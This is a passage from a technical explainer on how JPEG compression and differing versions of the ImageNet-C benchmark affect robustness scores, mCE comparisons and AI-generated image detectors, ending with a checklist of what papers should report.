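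They also tried a more direct method, adding a layer to existing encoders and training it to hide JPEG settings. This improved accuracy on the same three test sets for many models, especially the most sensitive ones, but sometimes reduced it for less sensitive ones such as the self-supervised DINOv2. Sensitivity to JPEG may therefore lower some models' ImageNet-C scores. Running the same test on images corrupted in memory would show whether the gain comes from reducing the effect of JPEG compression or of the corruptions themselves.

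### Detectors of AI-generated images

Encoding can matter most when it reveals the correct answer. In GenImage, a large dataset for training and testing detectors of AI-generated images, the real photographs were JPEGs and the generated pictures were PNGs. A detector could therefore do well by recognising JPEG compression, and the detector described earlier partly did so.

Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors trained on GenImage had learned from differences in image size as well as compression. Removing both differences from the data made the detectors much more robust to JPEG compression. It also significantly changed how well they recognised pictures from generators not in their training data. Earlier comparisons of detectors on this dataset may therefore have partly measured how well they recognised file formats and image sizes.

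This problem matters in practice because a generated picture is easy to save as a JPEG. A detector that has learned to associate JPEG with real photographs may then classify the copy as real, even though the picture has hardly changed.

Researchers can remove the format difference by compressing the generated pictures too. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) does this with a small subset of GenImage, 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures, using JPEG qualities close to those of the real photographs. It also tests detectors on Synthbuster, a dataset with no JPEG compression in either the real or the generated pictures. A detector cannot score well there by recognising JPEG, but a good score does not show how well it handles the compressed pictures people usually see online. The paper therefore adds pictures from social networks such as Reddit,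 Facebook and X.

Another check is to report results separately for each source of real photographs. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does this, grouping datasets by whether their real photographs are compressed. Its detector uses a lossless compression network to model real images and flags pictures that do not fit the model. The paper argues that format differences should not affect this approach, but if the network learned from JPEG photographs, it might still treat JPEG traces as a normal part of a real image. Similar results on compressed and uncompressed photographs are better evidence that format does not affect the detector than the argument about its design.

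Sensitivity to fine pixel detail can also help a network detect generated images. Stojnić and colleagues tested this by comparing the features their ResNet-50s extracted from each picture with those of known real and generated pictures. The network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% across 19 test sets, only a little better than guessing. The networks trained with strong links between JPEG settings and labels did noticeably better.

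They conclude that these networks pay more attention to the low-level patterns that distinguish generated pictures. But if the real and generated pictures had different compression histories, a network sensitive to JPEG could have used that difference instead. Saving all the pictures with the same settings would reduce the difference, though traces of earlier compression could remain. Lossless originals of both kinds would allow a cleaner test.

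## Comparing published robustness scores

Two papers that report ImageNet-C scores may have tested their models on different images. Some researchers download the released JPEG files, some use a rebuilt copy from TensorFlow, and others corrupt photographs in memory. These choices can change a score by several points, enough to make the worse of two models look better.

### The versions in use

| Version | Form of the corrupted images | Image width in pixels | Same noise for everyone? |
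|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-C files | JPEG | 224 | Yes |
| Released Tiny ImageNet-C files | Probably JPEG | 64 | Yes |
| TensorFlow's rebuilt ImageNet-C | Probably PNG | 224 | Yes, within one release |
| Programs that corrupt in memory | Pixel values, not saved | Varies | Only with a fixed seed |
| Released CIFAR-10-C files | Raw arrays | 32 | Yes |

Besides the standard set, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide three versions in other sizes: Tiny ImageNet-C, a 64-pixel version of the full ImageNet-C, and an edition for Inception networks. Researchers cannot freely convert one size to another, because shrinking a corrupted image also changes the corruption. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) therefore used Tiny ImageNet-C for its networks, which took 64-pixel images. If the Tiny ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, as the benchmark's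 README implies, compression probably damages them more than the standard files, because each 8-by-8-pixel block covers a larger share of the picture.

TensorFlow's rebuilt copy is a program that applies the 15 standard corruptions and the four extra ones to ImageNet images that users supply themselves. It fixes the random numbers, so every run should give the same result. The default release, 3.1.0, corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing. Another release, 5.0.0, has no notes on what changed. A paper that uses this copy therefore needs to give the release number.

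Images from the default release are probably lossless. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the library saves pixel arrays as PNG files unless a dataset's code specifies another format, and this dataset's public description mentions no other format. The code could still specify JPEG or compress the images at an earlier step. Anyone with a copy can check by subtracting the matching clean image from a noisy one and comparing the noise in the red and green values. The two are uncorrelated without compression, but JPEG's colour averaging would give them a correlation of roughly 0.57.

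Programs that corrupt images in memory also differ from one another. imgaug, a Python library for altering images, runs an existing package of the benchmark's corruptions and can fix the random seed. yamle's adapted code implements motion blur differently and accepts images of any size. The 204-model project, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, uses its own fast code for every standard corruption except glass blur. TorchUncertainty can either corrupt images in memory or download the released files, so readers cannot tell which version a paper used from the library's name alone.

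The order of operations can matter even more than the choice of program. TorchUncertainty's tutorial corrupts small CIFAR-10 pictures and then enlarges them for display, whereas the 204-model project resizes and crops photographs before corrupting them. Suppose a researcher followed the tutorial's order with an ImageNet photograph, adding noise at full size and then shrinking the shorter side from 415 pixels to 256. Each side shrinks by a factor of $s = 415/256 \approx 1.62$. The usual method, linear interpolation with smoothing, would leave this share of the noise energy:

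$$\left(\frac{2}{3s}\right)^2 \approx 0.17$$

The noise's standard deviation would fall to about 41% of its original value. Gaussian noise at severity 5 would drop from 0.38 to about 0.16, which is weaker than the benchmark's severity 3 (0.18), but the paper could still report it as severity 5.

CIFAR-10-C is simpler because its released files are uncompressed. The release page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes NumPy array files with 10,000 images at each severity. One archive on the page is 2.9 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of 19 corruption types stored uncompressed at three bytes per pixel.

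### How papers identify their images

A paper can identify the standard ImageNet-C files by citing their record on Zenodo, a site for sharing research data, so that readers can download the same files. *On the Detection of Anomalous or Out-Of-Distribution Data in Vision Models* (2024), which tests whether statistical methods can detect corrupted images, gives the record's permanent identifier in a footnote.

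The dataset description in *SwordBench* (May 2026) specifies the number of corruption types and severities, but not whether the images came from the JPEG files. The tests use five random seeds, but these could control the noise or some other part of the experiment. *SwordBench* concentrates on Gaussian and shot noise because only these corruptions consistently lowered accuracy across several image encoders. Compression alters both heavily, so the version of the images matters here. This single example does not show how common the omission is in recent papers.

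### The case for the released files

According to the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, the benchmark's maintainers strongly prefer that researchers use the released JPEG files, so that everyone tests on the same images. Ford and colleagues ask researchers to keep results from the JPEG files separate from results on uncompressed images when they compare methods. They note that the published scores for Stylized ImageNet, a training set with altered textures, came from the JPEG files. Lopes and colleagues report scores for both versions. A researcher can follow this advice by using the released files, saying so, and adding a second set of scores from uncompressed images.

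One of the maintainers' reasons is that the files make the test deterministic, but random variation in the noise has little effect on a large test set. Let $p_i$ be the probability, over different draws of the noise, that a model labels photograph $i$ correctly. For $n$ photographs with independent noise, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy $A$ is

$$\mathrm{sd}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

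When random noise is redrawn for each test, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on 50,000 photographs is at most 0.22 percentage points. The real figure should be lower, because photographs that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the variance. With 1,000 photographs the limit is 1.6 points, so using the same noise in every test is more useful when the test is small.

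The maintainers' other reason, consistency, is stronger. Two programs can implement motion blur differently or apply it at different image sizes, and a fixed seed does not remove these differences. Using the released files avoids them and lets researchers compare new models with the many older ones already scored on the same files.

Consistency does not require JPEG, though. The maintainers could have released lossless files, at the cost of more storage. A 224-pixel colour image takes 150,528 bytes, so all 3.75 million images would take about 560 gigabytes as raw pixels. PNG would shrink many of them, but not the noisy ones by much. Even at severity 1, the Gaussian noise needs at least

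$$\log_2\!\big(20.4\sqrt{2\pi e}\big) \approx 6.4$$

bits per colour value, out of the 8 in the raw image. PNG could therefore save at most about 20%, ignoring values clipped to black or white. A researcher need not store the full set at once, however. One corruption type at one severity takes 7.5 gigabytes, and a program can create it with a fixed seed, test the model and delete it.

Lossless files would also produce more consistent pixels than JPEGs do. The JPEG standard lets decoders round slightly differently, and decoders also differ in how they spread the averaged colours back over the pixels. Two research groups with identical JPEG files can therefore give their models slightly different images.

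The argument for using JPEG is stronger when the model will receive JPEGs in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the real world. Sensor noise and fog both affect an image before the camera saves the file, so applying the corruption before JPEG compression, as in the released images, is realistic for many photographs. The in-memory test better suits a model that works directly on uncompressed camera video.

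The released files still don't closely resemble ordinary photographs, because a phone compresses a picture before any software shrinks it, whereas the maintainers compressed pictures that were already small. A realistic test would add the corruption at full size, save the picture at a typical quality, and then shrink it.

On balance, the released files are better for comparing a model with published results, and uncompressed images are better for measuring how noise itself affects a model. A paper about noise training needs both, but it does not need two datasets, because a program can corrupt an image, score the model, compress and decode the same image in memory, and score the model again. At 1,000 images per second, scoring all 3.75 million images again would take about an hour, plus the time for compression.

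### Accuracy scores from different versions

Mixing versions can change the apparent benefit of noise training. The table gives this benefit, in percentage points, for each combination of versions, using Ford and colleagues' two Inception v3 networks. All the averages cover the same 11 corruption types, and the differences are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Plain model | Noise-trained model | Apparent benefit |
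|---|---|---|
| 45.0%, in memory | 52.6%, in memory | +7.6 |
| 40.0%, files | 43.8%, files | +3.9 |
| 45.0%, in memory | 43.8%, files | −1.1 |
| 40.0%, files | 52.6%, in memory | +12.6 |

The noise-trained model scores higher than the plain model in both versions, but it appears to score lower when its result comes from the files and the plain model's comes from memory. The overall file average that Ford and colleagues published, 42.7%, would widen this apparent deficit to 2.3 points because it includes three more corruption types.

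The opposite mistake is probably more tempting. A research group might test its new method in memory and copy the plain model's score from an older paper that used the files. Noise training would then appear to add 12.6 points, more than three times the benefit measured on the files alone. Even a method that did nothing would appear to add 5.0 points, because the plain model scores that much higher in memory.

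Mixed comparisons can be just as misleading for a single corruption. On Gaussian noise, the plain model scored 40.3% in memory and the noise-trained model scored 40.3% from the files, so training on noise would seem to have no effect on noisy images. On defocus blur, the noise-trained model was ahead by 3.1 points in memory and 1.8 points on the files, but comparing the plain model in memory (40.3%) with the noise-trained model on the files (32.9%) would put the plain model ahead by 7.4 points.

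These mixed comparisons are wrong whether or not JPEG caused the whole gap between the two versions.

### mCE with the wrong baseline

A less obvious version of the same mistake is to test a new model in memory and divide its errors by AlexNet's published ones, which come from the JPEG files. The result for each corruption type is

$$\frac{E^{f}_{\text{memory}}}{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{files}}} = \frac{E^{f}_{\text{memory}}}{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{memory}}} \times \frac{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{memory}}}{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{files}}}$$

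The first factor on the right is the correct corruption error for images in memory. The second is a correction the researcher has left out. If AlexNet makes 5% fewer errors on images in memory than on the files, every calculated corruption error is 5% too low.

The next table uses AlexNet's published errors to normalize both sets of Ford and colleagues' scores, averaged over the 12 corruption types they tested in both versions. Lower scores are better. The tested models' errors and AlexNet's errors come from the same version only in the first column of scores.

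| Model | Errors from files | Errors in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.3 | 71.1 |
| Noise-trained | 72.2 | 60.1 |

The plain model appears to improve by 8%, although the model itself is unchanged. Its error on the in-memory images (71.1) also makes it appear slightly better than the noise-trained model tested on the files (72.2).

A mistake of this size could change the rankings on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The README lists nine methods for ResNet-50, with mCEs from 53.6 to 75.3, and a plain ResNet-50 at 76.7. If the plain model's mCE fell by the same 8%, to about 70.6, the model would rank above two of the nine methods.

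Dividing by the wrong AlexNet errors does less harm when a paper tests all its models in memory and uses the same divisors for each. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do, even one that gets everything wrong. The baseline only sets the weight of each corruption type, so the models' mCEs can still be compared with one another, though not with mCEs from papers that used the files. A baseline with 100% error makes mCE a plain average of error rates, so AlexNet's errors are not needed.

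The names of scores can also mislead. Lopes and colleagues call their score on the JPEG files "Original mCE". Their "mCE" is measured without the extra compression and has a different baseline. Comparing Patch Gaussian's "mCE" of 0.872 with the plain ResNet-50's "Original mCE" of 0.753 would wrongly suggest that Patch Gaussian makes a model less robust, when it improves both scores.

Scores for plain models also vary between papers. Lopes and colleagues' preprint gives a plain ResNet-50 an mCE of 75.3 on the files, Hendrycks and Dietterich give 76.7, and the README cites 80.6 from another version of Lopes and colleagues' paper. The choice of baseline changes how large a method's improvement looks. Lopes and colleagues' method, Patch Uniform, scores 74.3, which is 3% better than 76.7 but 8% better than 80.6. The README says the improvement is larger than its table suggests.

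### Comparisons that remain sound

The safest comparisons are between models that one research group tested on the same images, with the same preparation and corruption types. These comparisons hold for the version of the images tested, either in memory or saved as JPEG files, but may not hold for the other. For example, noise training lowered the contrast score of Ford and colleagues' model by 6.2 points on the in-memory images but by only 0.1 points on the files.

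Scores from two papers that both use the released files are roughly comparable, but a small difference between them is weak evidence that one model is more robust. The three plain ResNet-50 scores above span more than 5 points of mCE, while noise training improved the same network's mCE on the files by only 1.4 points in Lopes and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can subtract much of this variation if they train their own plain model, but not if they copy its score from elsewhere.

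If two papers used different versions of the test images, readers can still check whether each method improved on its own plain model, but they should not compare the sizes of the improvements, particularly when one method trains on noise. Comparisons that leave out the noise corruptions are safer. Without them, the two versions ranked almost all pairs of Lopes and colleagues' ResNet-50 models in the same order.

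Very large differences probably also persist across versions. DeepAugment+AugMix, the best method on the README's leaderboard, has an mCE 23 points below the plain ResNet-50's, nearly twice the 12-point change that switching versions caused for the noise-trained Inception model. But that change was measured on only one network, and another network's score could change more.

Scores on the released CIFAR-10-C arrays do not have this problem, but they cannot be compared with ImageNet-C scores because the two benchmarks use different images and labels.

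### What a paper should report

Most of the information that readers need fits in a few sentences:

- The version of the images. For downloaded files, this means the dataset's record or release number. For images corrupted in memory, it means the name and version of the program and the random seed.
- The JPEG quality and chroma subsampling, if the images went through JPEG after corruption. Quality alone is not enough. TensorFlow's *encode jpeg* function uses quality 95 and averages the colours by default. At that quality, no colour step in the standard tables is larger than 10, so rounding has little effect on strong noise, but colour averaging alone still removes about 41% of the noise energy.
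- The image size, both when the program applied the corruption and when the image entered the network.
- The order of resizing, cropping, corruption and compression.
- The program that decoded the JPEGs, with its version and any settings that affect how it restores colour.
- Any noise or JPEG compression used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich already ask researchers to say whether they trained on the benchmark's corruptions. JPEG deserves the same treatment because every image in the released files has gone through it.
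- The baseline's error rates for each corruption type, and the version of the images on which the researchers measured them. A paper should give its own models' error rates in the same form, preferably at each severity. Readers can then calculate averages over whichever corruptions two papers share, and replace a baseline that came from the wrong version.
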